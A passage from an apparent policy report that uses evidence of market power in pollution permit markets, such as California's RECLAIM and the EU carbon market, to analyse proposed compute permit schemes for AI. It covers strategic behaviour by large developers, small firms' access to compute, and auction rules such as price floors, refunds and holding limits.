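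For the third test, Kolstad and Wolak worked out what costs the five largest producers appeared to have in mind when they bid. A producer that maximises its profit charges more above its cost when it faces less competition. If *P* is the market price and ε is the percentage change in demand for the producer's electricity when the price rises by 1%, its cost should be

*P* × (1 + 1/ε).

For example, a price of $100 and an ε of −4 imply a cost of $75. Kolstad and Wolak found that an extra dollar of fuel cost raised the implied cost by about a dollar, as it should, but an extra dollar of permit cost raised it by significantly less. This suggests that producers did not treat permits as a full cost when they bid.

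A real shortage could explain the rise in permit prices without any manipulation, because gas-fired plants had to replace the missing imports just as the regulator was reducing the number of permits. But a shortage would not by itself explain why some producers paid more than other buyers for the same permits.

Montero suggests these producers may have had less bargaining power. Firms negotiated many permit deals privately, and a producer in a hurry to sell electricity at record prices might not have haggled over permits. He concedes that this fits poorly with the third test, because a producer that needed the permits should have included their cost in its bids. But the thin market might explain that result. Kolstad and Wolak believe anyone trying to sell many permits would have driven the price back down. A producer with permits to spare could therefore have valued them at much less than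 the average price.

Kolstad and Wolak call their results "far from conclusive" and note that some of the plants may have had to run to keep the local grid reliable. The first test is the most convincing of the three because it compares buyers in the same market and the difference appears only once permits had become valuable. Montero mentions a separate study that found some facilities holding too many permits, and speculates that market power may have contributed.

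Producers could use this strategy without a large share of the permits, but it required a market in which different buyers paid different prices, and some prospect of having to justify their electricity bids to a regulator. AI developers do not generally have to justify their prices to a regulator, so the same scheme is unlikely in a compute market. But a developer that received most of its permits free could have a simpler reason to want permits to be expensive.

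### European electricity companies and free permits

In the first phase of the EU's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, governments gave away most permits, and firms could not save them for the second phase. The price was above €20 for much of that phase and at one point passed €30. In April 2006 the first emissions figures showed that firms had more permits than they needed. The price fell by about half and was close to zero by the middle of 2007. Over the three years, firms received 6,868 million permits and emitted 6,215 million tons of carbon dioxide.

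Hintermann (2011), in *Market Power, Permit Allocation and Efficiency in Emission Permit Markets*, points out that fuel prices and the weather explain very little of the permit price before the crash, and proposes market power as a possible cause. One objection is that the largest firms in the market were electricity companies, and most of them had to buy permits, so in Hahn's model they would have wanted a low price.

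Hintermann's answer is that the permit price also affects the price of electricity. A company that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it, so it counts the permit as a cost and charges customers for it. Suppose a company generates *Q* MWh, uses *x* permits and receives *e* of them free. If a €1 rise in the permit price adds *c* euros to the price of each MWh, the company's profit changes by about

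*cQ* − (*x* − *e*).

The first term is the extra income from customers, and the second is the extra cost of the permits the company has to buy. It can gain from expensive permits even if it is a buyer.

In *Market power in emission permit markets*, Hintermann (2015) applied this reasoning to the ten largest electricity companies in the scheme, which produced 29% of its emissions. Even with the lowest value of *c* he considered plausible, 0.4, all ten gained from a higher permit price. RWE, a German company that burns a lot of coal, needed more than 191 million free permits to gain, and it received 414 million. By his figures, each extra euro on the permit price was worth about €220 million to RWE over the three years. The French company EdF, which emits little per MWh, would have gained even without free permits.

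A company can profit from a high price without having caused it, so Hintermann looked for companies that had at some point held more permits than they would need for the whole phase. Six of the ten had, either by buying too many or by selling too few. Since the permits would expire, the surplus was useless unless they could sell it.

One innocent explanation is that the companies were betting on a higher permit price. If so, they should have sold their surplus before the phase ended, but RWE, E.ON and EdF took in more permits than they transferred out during the final trading months. The other explanation is caution about future emissions. Hintermann tested this by forecasting emissions for the four companies with enough data. He treated caution as a sufficient explanation if a company's permits had at most a 95% chance of covering its emissions.

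| Company | Could a bet on the price explain its surplus? | Could caution explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| RWE | No | No |
| Vattenfall | Partly | No |
| E.ON | No | Yes |
| EdF | No | Yes |
| Suez and EnBW | Partly | Not tested |

Hintermann concludes that RWE and Vattenfall probably manipulated the price, and that the other four may have. He adds that conclusive proof is unlikely because outsiders cannot see how the companies made their decisions. Four large companies had no surplus, which counts against an industry-wide conspiracy. The published version, Hintermann (2017), *Market Power in Emission Permit Markets*, cautiously describes some firms' surpluses as consistent with manipulation.

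The ten companies finished the phase with about 30 million unused permits, less than 5% of the market's total surplus. RWE's 11 million equalled about 2.5% of its emissions. So few permits seem unlikely to have kept the price above €20 if everyone else had been ready to sell.

But many firms were not ready to sell. By April 2006, sites that had traded at least once accounted for only 51% of the cap. Hintermann calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration, which has a maximum of 10,000, of about 200 for all firms and about 800 for only those that had traded. Competition authorities would consider even 800 low. However, the usual interpretation of the index applies to firms that want to undercut one another, and here all the large companies wanted a high price. Hintermann thinks manipulation was most plausible in the first year or two, before smaller firms had learned to trade.

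He could not run the same test on later phases. Since 2008 firms have been able to save permits for the next phase, so a surplus may simply be savings.

Hintermann's theory also weakens the reassuring result from the sulphur market, because Liski and Montero did not consider how permit prices affected electricity prices. He suggests they may have left this out because American electricity was less deregulated. Where a regulator sets the electricity price, a company has less opportunity to profit from expensive permits.

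In a compute market, free allocation could have the same effect on large developers. Suppose a developer uses 100 permits and receives 80 of them free, and a $1 rise in the permit price lets every developer charge $0.60 more for the work it does with each permit. The developer earns $60 more from customers and pays $20 more for permits, so it gains $40. A newcomer that uses ten permits and receives none free earns $6 more but pays $10 more, so it loses $4. A university with no free permits and no paying customers bears the full $1 increase on every permit it uses.

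Hahn's remedy of giving a large firm exactly as many permits as it will use would make this worse, because the developer would pay nothing extra for permits and would gain the full $60.

### Firms that do not trade, and the April rush

Low participation in Europe continued after the market's early years. Borri, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets*, examined about 2.8 million registry records from 2005 to September 2022. In an average year, 37% of regulated companies did not trade. The share was almost 60% in the first phase and about 23% in the phase that began in 2021. A company that did not trade in one year was about 40 percentage points more likely than an active company to stay out the next year.

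These figures somewhat overstate how many firms ignored the market. The registry does not identify parent companies, so a group that trades through only one subsidiary appears as one active company and several inactive ones.

The companies that did trade bought heavily in April, when they had to surrender permits for the previous year's emissions. Their net purchases that month averaged 197 million permits, about 18 times the typical figure for other months. From 2009 to 2022, the permit price rose by an average of 8.6% in April, more than in any other month. In a market without obstacles to trade, companies would expect this rise and buy earlier, which would spread the increase over the year.

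Borri and colleagues explain the April rush with a model in which it takes effort to trade. A company that expects to be short of permits decides how much attention to pay to the market, and more attention makes it likelier to buy before April. If it has not bought by then, it must buy in April whatever the price. Banks and other traders supply the permits, but they charge more when they have to supply a lot at once. The April premium, meaning the extra price in that month, is

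premium = φ × *D*,

where *D* is the number of permits that companies still need in April and φ measures how much each one raises the price. A higher premium gives companies more reason to buy early, which reduces *D*. The model settles at the premium where these two effects balance.

With φ and the cost of attention estimated from the European data, the model gives a premium of 6.8% and an extra cost to late buyers of about €237 million a year. If attention costs every company the same, companies with small shortages are more likely to buy late in the model, because they have less to gain from watching the market.

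Borri and colleagues then simulated a rule change that split companies into four groups of similar size with different deadlines. If companies had not changed their behaviour, each deadline would have had a quarter of the original demand, and the premium would have fallen to roughly a quarter of its original level. But a lower premium makes waiting cheaper, so more companies waited and total last-minute demand rose by 53%. The premium still fell by 58%, to 2.8%, and the extra amount that late buyers paid fell by 41%. The cap and total emissions stayed the same.

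The simulation assumes that the four deadlines are far enough apart for banks to be ready again each time, and that nobody moves permits between them to profit from price differences. RECLAIM randomly assigned firms to one of two deadlines six months apart, partly to avoid large price swings, but Kolstad and Wolak suggest that this may have failed in 2000. Staggered deadlines can spread out a rush for permits, but they don't relieve a real shortage because they don't add to the year's supply.

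This is evidence of friction in trading, not of manipulation. Every company in the model is too small to influence the April premium, which would exist even if none of them tried to exploit it. The timing also does not fit a last-minute squeeze by a large holder, because most of the April rise came in the first half of the month, as companies' verified emissions became known.

The price also did not fall back in the ten trading days after the deadline, as it probably would have if a temporary rush had been the only cause. Some of the April rise may therefore reflect news about emissions, in which case staggered deadlines would reduce the rise by less than the model predicts.

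Borri and colleagues also found that when regulated companies bought heavily from banks and other traders, the price tended to rise over the following months. After the researchers adjusted for the time of year, only purchases by companies that traded often predicted these rises. Those companies may have known more than others about how scarce permits would become. In a compute market, a large developer would know about its own chip orders and training plans long before they affected the permit price. It could profit by buying permits early from smaller firms, even if it could not influence the price.

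### How far these cases apply to compute

These pollution markets had many more participants than frontier AI has. RECLAIM had more than 360, and the EU scheme covers thousands of companies. A broad compute cap would still be about as concentrated as the sulphur market, since the five leading developers account for 38% of operating AI compute and the four power companies received 42.5% of early permits. A cap on frontier training would be unlike any of the pollution markets, because five or so companies might need nearly all the permits.

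Even a broad compute market could be more concentrated than it looks. If users who never trade permits held half of all compute, and the five leading developers all traded, OpenAI's share of the active market would be 22% instead of 11%. On the figures given earlier, the five developers' contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise from about 330 to about 1,300. Small laboratories without a trading desk are the most likely to stay out, particularly if they receive free permits that roughly match their needs.

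Power companies also had less reason to want one another short of permits than frontier AI developers do, because AI developers compete directly for the lead. Many American utilities served separate territories at regulated prices. The large European companies could all profit from the same high permit price, and the suspected strategy in California was to raise electricity prices, not to stop a competitor from operating. The lack of proven exclusion in pollution markets is therefore weak evidence that it would not happen in AI.

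Outside researchers might also discover strategic behaviour too late. The EU registry publishes individual transactions after three years, and Hintermann's 2015 paper concerned permits that had expired almost seven years earlier. Electricity customers who had overpaid could at least hope for compensation, but a developer that had run out of compute at a critical moment might no longer be in business.

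## Would small firms and universities get more compute?

Small users would probably get more compute if the scheme exempted them, and less if it made them buy permits that established companies had received free. Giving small users free permits would help less than it might seem, because they would still need access to hardware.

Access to compute could mean holding permits, getting computing time or earning money from permit sales. A regulator who wants to know whether small users are getting more compute should measure their computing time, not their permits. A university with 100 permits and no chips can't run an experiment. If it sells the permits, it can pay for a research post but still can't run the experiment. A laboratory exempt from the scheme holds no permits, yet it can use as much compute as it can afford.

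### Would start-ups have permits to sell?

Bornstein and Bedi expect small companies to earn income from permits, but that would require those companies to use less power per FLOP than the benchmark allows. The limited evidence suggests that large companies are more likely to do so.

Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, as Bornstein and Bedi themselves note. This is an imperfect measure of power per FLOP, because emissions per prompt also fall when a company uses cleaner electricity or needs fewer calculations per answer. But large developers also have better access to efficient hardware. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a study of the rental market up to March 2026, found that AI laboratories dominate contracts of four to five years, often for clusters of 24,000 or more Nvidia GB300 chips. The laboratories help design these clusters and have engineers who can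 get the most out of them. Smaller developers more often rent for one to three years and may have to take older chips. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) points out that training on older chips takes significantly more energy.

Ordinary businesses may do even worse. TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* cites a finding that companies leave 95% of their AI chip capacity unused, and idle chips still draw some power. Its author works for a company that promotes an alternative to conventional clouds. The figure also measures how often businesses use their chips, not the power used per FLOP. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of large and small developers.

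If large companies are more efficient, money flows the wrong way, from small companies to large ones. Suppose the benchmark is one permit per unit of FLOP and permits cost $60. A large company runs 1,000 units, needs 0.9 permits for each and has 100 permits to spare. Five small companies run 100 units each, need 1.2 permits per unit and are each 20 permits short. Together they pay the large company $6,000 for the 100 permits they lack.

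The formula also leaves out savings like DeepSeek's, which came partly from needing fewer calculations. Suppose a start-up receives 100 permits, uses 80 and sells 20. If its engineers then find a way to serve the same customers with half the FLOP, it receives 50 permits, uses 40 and sells 10. It saves on electricity and machines, but its income from permits halves.

Many small companies would receive no permits, because Bornstein and Bedi's proposal covers only companies that use more than a certain number of FLOP. Their example of a newer, smaller company is Harvey AI, which makes software for lawyers. If a company like that buys AI outputs from a frontier developer, the developer does the computation and gets the permits. An efficient company below the threshold might want to join voluntarily, but it would have to pay for measurement and paperwork.

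A start-up that does have permits to sell needs a fair price, which a dominant buyer may not offer. Selling also means giving up compute, unless the start-up has no machines to run it on. At 0.8 permits per unit of FLOP, a start-up that sells 20 permits gives up 25 units.

Even at a fair price, the income from selling spare permits could be small next to the cost of machines. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that one megawatt, the size of permit in Bornstein and Bedi's example, runs about 480 Nvidia GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell generation. In *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, Sen reported in late 2026 that SpaceX was charging smaller customers $10 to $12 an hour for a Blackwell chip. At $10, renting 480 chips costs about $42 million a year. A start-up that uses 20% less power than the benchmark would receive 1.25 permits for this computing and could sell the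 spare quarter. For that sale to cover even a tenth of its rent, permits would have to cost nearly $17 million each, or about $1,900 per megawatt-hour, which is many times the price of the electricity.

### A permit is no use without a machine

Permits could become that expensive if they were much scarcer than chips. Permits and chips are complements, meaning that each is worth little without the other.

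Suppose the first unit of computing is worth $200 to users and each further unit is worth $1 less. Running a machine costs $20 per unit. If there are 100 permits and enough chips for 150 units, users run 100 units and the last is worth about $100. Chip owners have idle machines, so they compete until the rent falls to $20, and a permit costs the remaining $80. But if there are only enough chips for 80 units, the last unit is worth about $120 and 20 permits are left over, so permits are worth nothing and the rent is $120. A university that received free permits in the second market would gain nothing, however many it received.

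A start-up with valuable permits can still lose most of the benefit to its cloud provider. In the next example, a start-up has a free permit for one unit of computing, and that computing would be worth $100 to it. The machine again costs $20 to run. The last three rows assume that only one cloud company has a machine available and charges as much as the start-up will pay.

| Situation | Start-up could sell its permit for | Rent | Start-up keeps | Cloud company's profit |
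|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several cloud companies compete | $60 | $20 | $80 | $0 |
| One cloud company | $60 | $40 | $60 | $20 |
| One cloud company, also the only permit buyer | $10 | $90 | $10 | $70 |
| One cloud company, and no resale of permits | $0 | $100 | $0 | $80 |

The start-up gets the same computing in every row, but the amount it keeps ranges from $80 to nothing. Being able to sell the permit to somebody else protects it. A regulator might ban resale to keep permits with small users, but the ban would give the permit's whole value to the cloud company.

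The cloud company may also compete with the start-up. Suppose it sells its own AI service and would lose $30 of profit if the start-up got the compute. It now won't rent out the machine for less than $50. The start-up won't pay more than $40, because it can sell its permit for $60. So the start-up sells the permit and goes without the compute.

Even the largest companies that rent compute worry about this. In its IPO filing, Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic warned that the three can see its prices and might favour their own models. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic also saw a risk to its access to compute.

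Companies list even remote risks in such filings, so this does not show that a provider has ever withheld compute. Amazon and Google also own parts of Anthropic and would lose money if it failed. Anthropic has promised to spend about $270 billion with the three companies, which gives them good reason to keep it as a customer. A start-up with a small budget and no such investors has much less protection.

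A small firm could buy its own chips instead of renting. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that some companies that had relied entirely on rented machines were starting to buy chips because they struggled to rent enough. But buying takes a lot of cash. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that one Nvidia chip's price rose from about $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000 in 2026.

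### What small customers faced in 2026

Even without a cap, small customers already pay more to rent compute when it is scarce. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Semafor reported in May that the hourly price of a Blackwell chip had doubled since February.

Contract terms may have been a bigger obstacle than prices. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Cloud providers often wanted as much as 30% upfront, and some asked start-ups to find a guarantor, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* describes three-year commitments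 in India too.

Microsoft required customers who wanted Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year, according to Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026). A start-up backed by Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, needed 120 chips for two months in 2025 and could not find a suitable contract. Microsoft's minimum is 50 times that much chip time. Y Combinator eventually set up a cluster for its own start-ups.

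Large customers also had to commit for years, but they could afford to, and many had booked ahead. Amazon's chief executive said the company's large blocks of capacity were mostly taken through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Amazon kept some machines for customers without long contracts, though some users reported trouble getting even ordinary servers at short notice.

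Companies that could not get a contract turned to brokers. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes an opaque network of middlemen who advertise spare capacity on WhatsApp and Telegram. More formal brokers have also appeared, including Ornn, a start-up that finds short-term capacity for other start-ups, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*.

The shortage may have started to ease. Contract prices for two of the newest Nvidia chips fell by 10% in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Elon Musk said blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while large, well-networked blocks were getting more expensive. Sen reported that SpaceX's price for smaller customers had fallen from about $15 to between $10 and $12, closer to what Anthropic and Google had been paying. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by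 Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also described a sudden surplus. However, World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* notes that the main price indices had stayed fairly stable, although they draw mostly on smaller cloud companies.

One month of falling prices is limited evidence, but it suggests that small customers' disadvantage depends partly on how scarce machines are. Under a permit scheme, they would have to buy permits as well as computing capacity. A start-up that signed a three-year lease would need new permits every year, at prices it could not know when it signed. If permits became too expensive, it would be paying rent for machines it could not afford to run. Delays could also leave a start-up with permits it could not use. Arcee, a start-up that develops open models, lost a deal for computing capacity when its partner's data centre ran late. If Arcee had already bought permits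 for that year, it would have had to sell them, save them or lose them.

A cloud company could offer machine time with permits included, which would spare start-ups much of this trouble. But customers would find it hard to tell how much of the price was for the permit, and large cloud companies would hold many of the permits meant for their smaller customers.

### Exempt users and newcomers

A user below the size threshold needs no permits and may benefit from a cap on larger users. Suppose there are chips for 100 units of computing, at a rent of $40 per unit. Large companies use 80 units, and use one fewer for every extra dollar they have to pay per unit. Small users take the other 20 units, and take one more for every $4 that the rent falls. The regulator then caps the large companies at 75 units and exempts the small users.

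| | No cap | Cap on large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per unit | $40 | $20 |
| Permit price | none | $25 |
| Large companies' cost per unit | $40 | $45 |
| Large companies' use | 80 | 75 |
| Small users' use | 20 | 25 |

The cap leaves five more units for small users, who take them only once the rent falls to $20. Chip owners lose the most, because their rental income halves. They would probably buy fewer chips in future, so some of the small users' gain would not last.

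The gain also depends on what large companies do with their spare chips. Christoph would cap only high-stakes training runs, so almost every university would be exempt. But a developer that could not use its chips for training could use them to answer customers' queries, and chip rents might then hardly fall. Companies do move chips between training and answering queries. IBTimes UK reported that when Musk asked to rent chips in December 2026, he wanted them for answering users so that he could use his own supercomputer mainly for training.

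Plan A offers small users no such benefit. It limits how many chips companies may build, so a binding cap would make chips scarcer and more expensive to rent for everyone, including a university that never needs a permit.

A newcomer large enough to need permits is worse off than an exempt user. In the example, it pays $45 per unit of computing instead of $40. An established company with free permits also bears a cost of $45, because it gives up the money it could have made by selling them, but it needs only $20 in cash. For ten units, the newcomer therefore has to raise $250 more than the established company. Many small operators in the compute market already pay double-digit interest rates, and at 15%, borrowing the extra $250 for a year would cost $37.50.

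Bornstein and Bedi's formula would soften this, because a newcomer would start earning free permits once its own FLOP counted. An auction would put everyone in the same position on permits, though large companies could still raise the cash more easily. Under either system, a start-up's costs could jump once it outgrew the exemption. In the example, they would rise from $20 to $45 per unit, less the value of any free permits.

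### Reserved permits, vouchers and public machines

A regulator could reserve some permits for small users that the scheme covers, or governments could help small users directly. Reserved permits would be most useful to a laboratory that already had machines. Vouchers for renting machines might seem better for other users, but they wouldn't themselves increase the number of machines available.

Suppose the government gives small users in the same market a $20 voucher for each unit they rent. Without a cap, the rent rises from $40 to $44 and small users pay $24 after the voucher. They use 24 units instead of 20, because large companies use less at the higher rent.

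With the cap, the voucher doesn't help small users while the number of chips stays fixed. Large companies still use all 75 units that their permits allow, so only 25 are left. Small users bid with their vouchers until the rent rises from $20 to $40. They still pay $20 after the voucher and use 25 units. The government pays $500 a year, and the higher rent goes to the chip owners. The permit price falls from $25 to $5, so anyone hoping to sell permits also loses. Over time, the higher rent would encourage cloud companies to add machines, which would benefit small users.

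Vouchers would not have solved the Y Combinator start-up's problem either, because it could not find a suitable contract. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that long contracts with the largest cloud companies are far beyond the budgets of most academics and many start-ups, and recommends developing spot and forward markets for compute. A spot market could let a laboratory rent machines for only two months, and forward contracts could let it fix the price in advance. Neither would make compute cheaper for a university that can't pay the market price.

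Public machines would help such a university directly. In the example with the cap, if the government adds new machines that supply two units of computing, small users get 27 units and the rent falls to $12. If the government instead rents two units from existing cloud companies and gives them to universities, small users still have 25 units in total, so the universities' extra units come from start-ups and other small users, at least until the cloud companies expand.

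Vipra and Myers West raised a related objection to the original proposal for the National AI Research Resource, an American programme to give researchers computing power. They argued that the proposal would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the big cloud companies, and that providing compute does not by itself make the market less concentrated. The objection is fair if the aim is to create competitors to those companies, but a researcher who only wants to run an experiment may not mind who owns the machine.

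Public programmes also start far behind industry. In 2023, Vipra and Myers West reported that the largest university model had used 1% of the compute of the largest industry model. Britain was planning to spend £100 million on public compute, while Amazon had announced $35 billion for data centres in Virginia alone. A programme on Britain's scale could support many modest experiments but not a frontier model.

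If a government built a supercomputer large enough for frontier work, the machine might need permits. Covering it is probably the best use of reserved permits, because universities would then receive the permits and the machine together. Exempting it would be simpler, but its compute would then be in addition to what the cap allows.

### Should recipients be free to resell?

Resale can help a university with no budget turn its permits into computing time. Suppose it receives 100 reserved permits, which sell for $60 each, and renting a machine costs $20 per unit. It can sell 25 permits for $1,500 and use the money to run the other 75. If the rent were $60, it could still run 50. In general, the share of its permits that it can use is

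permit price / (permit price + rent).

If the regulator bans resale, the university can't pay for machines and all 100 permits go unused.

The university might also sell all its permits for $6,000 and spend the money on something else. That may be sensible, but it wouldn't help a regulator who wanted more research done on large machines. The regulator could let recipients sell permits only if they spent the proceeds on computing, or only to other small users, which would keep the compute among them. Permits limited to small users would probably sell for less, though, and a poor university could then afford to use fewer of its own.

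Allowing resale also gives large developers a reason to seek permits reserved for small firms and universities. A large developer could set up or finance an apparently independent start-up, then buy its permits cheaply. A ban on resale would not reliably stop the developer from benefiting, because the start-up could keep the permits and do the developer's computing under contract. The regulator would have to check who owned the recipients and whose work they were doing.

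Not every seller is abusing the system. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported in December 2026 that AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on rented machines. According to World Journal, a broker said one of them earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. Some of these companies had rented too much, and more machines would stand idle if they could not pass them on.

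Microsoft withdraws machines from customers who leave them unused for a few hours, Exame reported. A regulator could similarly take back reserved permits that a university had not used by late in the year and offer them to other small users. It would have to announce the date in advance, and some universities would then run pointless jobs in the weeks before it to avoid receiving fewer permits the next year.

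## Which market rules limit these strategies, and what do they cost?

Several rules can limit what large permit holders do, but each has drawbacks, and a rule that restrains one strategy can make another easier. Nobody has tried any of them on compute permits. The evidence comes from carbon markets and models of them, and the compute figures below are worked examples.

### Why large bidders hold back at auctions

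If a regulator auctions every permit, firms have no baseline to inflate and no assistance factor to lobby over, and no developer starts with spare permits to withhold. But every developer has to raise the money to buy its permits, and the largest become buyers with a reason to keep the price low.

Carbon auctions usually charge every winner the same price. Goldner, Immorlica and Lucier (2019), in *Reducing Inefficiency in Carbon Auctions with Imperfect Competition*, show how a firm can profit by bidding less than a permit is worth to it. In their example, two firms compete for two permits, and winners pay the highest losing bid. The first firm values each permit at $10. The second values one permit at $6 and another at $1. If both firms bid their true values, the first wins both permits at $6 each and gains $8. If it instead bids $10 for one permit and $1 for the other, each firm wins one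 permit, the price falls to $1, and the first firm gains $9.

Economists call this bid shading. It suits large bidders because the lower price applies to every permit they still win. In the example, it reduces the total value of the permits from $20 to $16. Goldner and colleagues assume that each permit allows pollution that does $9 of harm. Compared with selling no permits, honest bidding then leaves society $2 better off, while bid shading leaves it $2 worse off.

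Montero points out that a large firm may not need to bid, because it can buy permits from the winners afterwards. In the earlier market with a cap of 90 units, it could let the small firms buy every permit and then buy 36 from them at $12 each, as it would if they had received the permits free. Small firms could hold out for a higher price if the rules let them save permits.

The regulator could make bid shading riskier by changing the number of permits after seeing the bids. Goldner and colleagues doubt that this suits government permits, because firms expect the government to commit to a fixed number. A developer planning a long training run would have particular reason to object.

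### Price floors

With a price floor, the regulator refuses to sell permits below a set price, so a large firm saves nothing by bidding less. The table shows the effect of adding a floor to an auction of all 90 permits, with the same large firm and small firms as before.

| Price floor | Large firm buys | Small firms buy | Unsold | Price | Revenue | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 54 | 0 | $12 | $1,080 | $864 |
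| $40 | 50 | 40 | 0 | $40 | $3,600 | $150 |
| $60 | 60 | 30 | 0 | $60 | $5,400 | $0 |
| $80 | 40 | 20 | 30 | $80 | $4,800 | $2,100 |

A floor at the competitive price of $60 removes the whole loss, and a floor of $40 removes most of it. A floor of $80 does more damage than the bid shading, because 30 permits go unsold. If the regulator is unsure of the competitive price, it should therefore set the floor slightly below its estimate.

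The improvement leaves small firms worse off. With a $60 floor, they get 30 units instead of 54 and pay five times as much per unit. The public gains $4,320 in revenue, and the regulator could spend some of it on machines for small users.

Goldner and colleagues propose basing the price floor on harm instead of the competitive price. The regulator sets the floor at the total harm if firms used every permit, divided by the number of permits. In their two-firm example, this gives a floor of $9. The second firm drops out and the first buys both permits, because a low second bid would no longer reduce the price.

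With this floor, strategic bidding provably leaves society with at least 1/3.15, or about 32%, of the net benefit that the same auction would produce with honest bids. That is the worst case, so the usual result could be much better. However, if one firm accounts for most of the demand and its needs vary widely, every auction with such a floor may do far worse than the best available alternative. A cap on frontier training could create a market like that. The regulator would also need to put a dollar figure on the harm from computing, which is much harder than for a ton of carbon dioxide.

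California set a price floor of $10 at its first carbon auction in 2012. The floor rises each year by 5% plus inflation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Amendments to the Regulation for the California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. Unsold state permits return only after two auctions in a row have cleared above the floor, and they can add at most 25% to the state permits in any later auction. These limits stop a weak auction's unsold permits from flooding the next one. Under the same rules, if large developers boycotted a compute auction, small firms might wait months for the unsold permits.

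### Refunds for honest bidders

In 2008, Montero proposed another remedy for bid shading. Each firm states how many permits it would buy at each price, and the regulator finds the single price at which demand equals supply. The regulator then refunds part of each firm's payment, so the firm's net payment equals what its permits would have been worth to the other bidders.

In the worked example, the small firms would use 60 permits, worth $3,600 to them, if the large firm took none. When the large firm takes 60, the small firms have 30 left, worth $2,700. The large firm therefore pays the difference of $900. At the auction price of $60 it would owe $3,600, so its refund is $2,700.

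The large firm has no reason to understate its demand, because the other firms' bids determine what it pays for any given number of permits. If it did, it would miss permits that are worth more to it than they would cost. The result is efficient, and the regulator doesn't need to know anything about the firms in advance.

But the large firm pays an average of $15 per permit while each small firm pays close to $60, because a very small firm has almost no effect on the others and so gets almost no refund. Montero found the same pattern when he simulated an auction of water-pollution permits for a river in southern Chile. One paper mill got back $577,913 of the $1.17 million it owed, while the smallest polluter, a wastewater plant, got back $38 of $23,599. A compute regulator would struggle to defend such prices in a scheme meant to help small developers.

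Montero also suggests returning more of the revenue through payments that don't depend on a firm's own bids. In the simulation, these left the small wastewater plant $590,680 better off on its permits. But each payment is roughly a share of what the other bidders pay, regardless of the recipient's size, so a developer could profit by registering its subsidiaries as separate bidders.

The refunds also make it cheaper for the large firm to keep permits from its rivals. Suppose it gains $50 for every permit they lack. In an ordinary auction it would buy 46 permits, because buying more would raise the price of all of them. With refunds, it would bid for about 77 and leave the small firms with 13. An ordinary auction with a $60 floor would give it 60 and leave them 30, so the floor, which is also simpler, is safer if the regulator suspects that developers want to hold back rivals.

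### Price ceilings and reserves

A price ceiling limits how far firms can push the price up. The regulator promises to sell extra permits at a set price, so nobody has to pay a large holder more than that. In the earlier example of a squeeze before the surrender date, a ceiling of $100 would let the holder of the eight missing permits charge at most $800 for them, instead of nearly $1,440.

The price ceiling also makes it harder to exclude rivals. If firms surrender permits at the end of the year, a rival can compute before buying permits, knowing the most they will cost. But total computing can then exceed the cap, as it can when firms may pay a penalty instead of surrendering permits. Exceeding the cap matters less in a scheme meant to save energy, like Bornstein and Bedi's, than in one meant to improve safety.

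California set its price ceiling for carbon permits at $65 in 2021 and raises it by 5% plus inflation each year. It sells permits at the ceiling only to companies that are short of permits for the next surrender date, and only as many as they need. These conditions stop a hoarder from buying these permits as well.

A reserve can relieve a squeeze without breaking the cap if the regulator fills it with permits kept out of the normal supply. California keeps two such stocks for sale at set prices below the price ceiling. According to the California Air Resources Board, they held about 156 million permits in total in January 2026. That is roughly half a year's supply for the market that California shares with Québec. By August 2024, the state had offered five reserve sales after high auction prices, but no qualified buyer had applied.

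The California Air Resources Board's *Summary of Comments and Agency Response* gives this lack of sales as one reason to add only 1% of each year's permits to the reserve after 2030. The unused reserve may still have discouraged hoarding, since everyone knew it was there. For compute, though, holding back half a year's permits would mean either forgoing a great deal of computing or setting a cap that was looser than it looked.

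Korea's sale of reserve permits in 2018 shows that a reserve can help when cautious firms refuse to sell. A compute regulator would need to act faster than Korea did, because a developer that has to wait for permits until just before the surrender date may already have cancelled its projects.

### Limits on buying and holding

Purchase and holding limits directly restrict a firm that wants to corner the market. California's carbon market has both, and the state adopted updated rules on 29 May 2026 (ICAP, *California Air Resources Board adopts regulatory updates to the Cap-and-Invest Program*, 2026). A company that must surrender permits can buy at most 25% of those on offer at an auction, while a trader with no emissions to cover can buy at most 4%.

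The holding limit is much lower, at 2.5 million permits plus 2.5% of the annual supply above 25 million. For 2026 that comes to 9.45 million, or about 3% of what California and Québec issue together. The limit falls as the cap tightens, which forces firms near it to sell or surrender permits. In January 2026, the California Air Resources Board was proposing a faster decline, which it expected to release about 22 million permits a year.

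The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power plants in north-eastern US states, also limits a bidder and its affiliates to 25% of the permits in each auction. It does not similarly limit how many permits they may hold, so a firm could keep buying after the auction.

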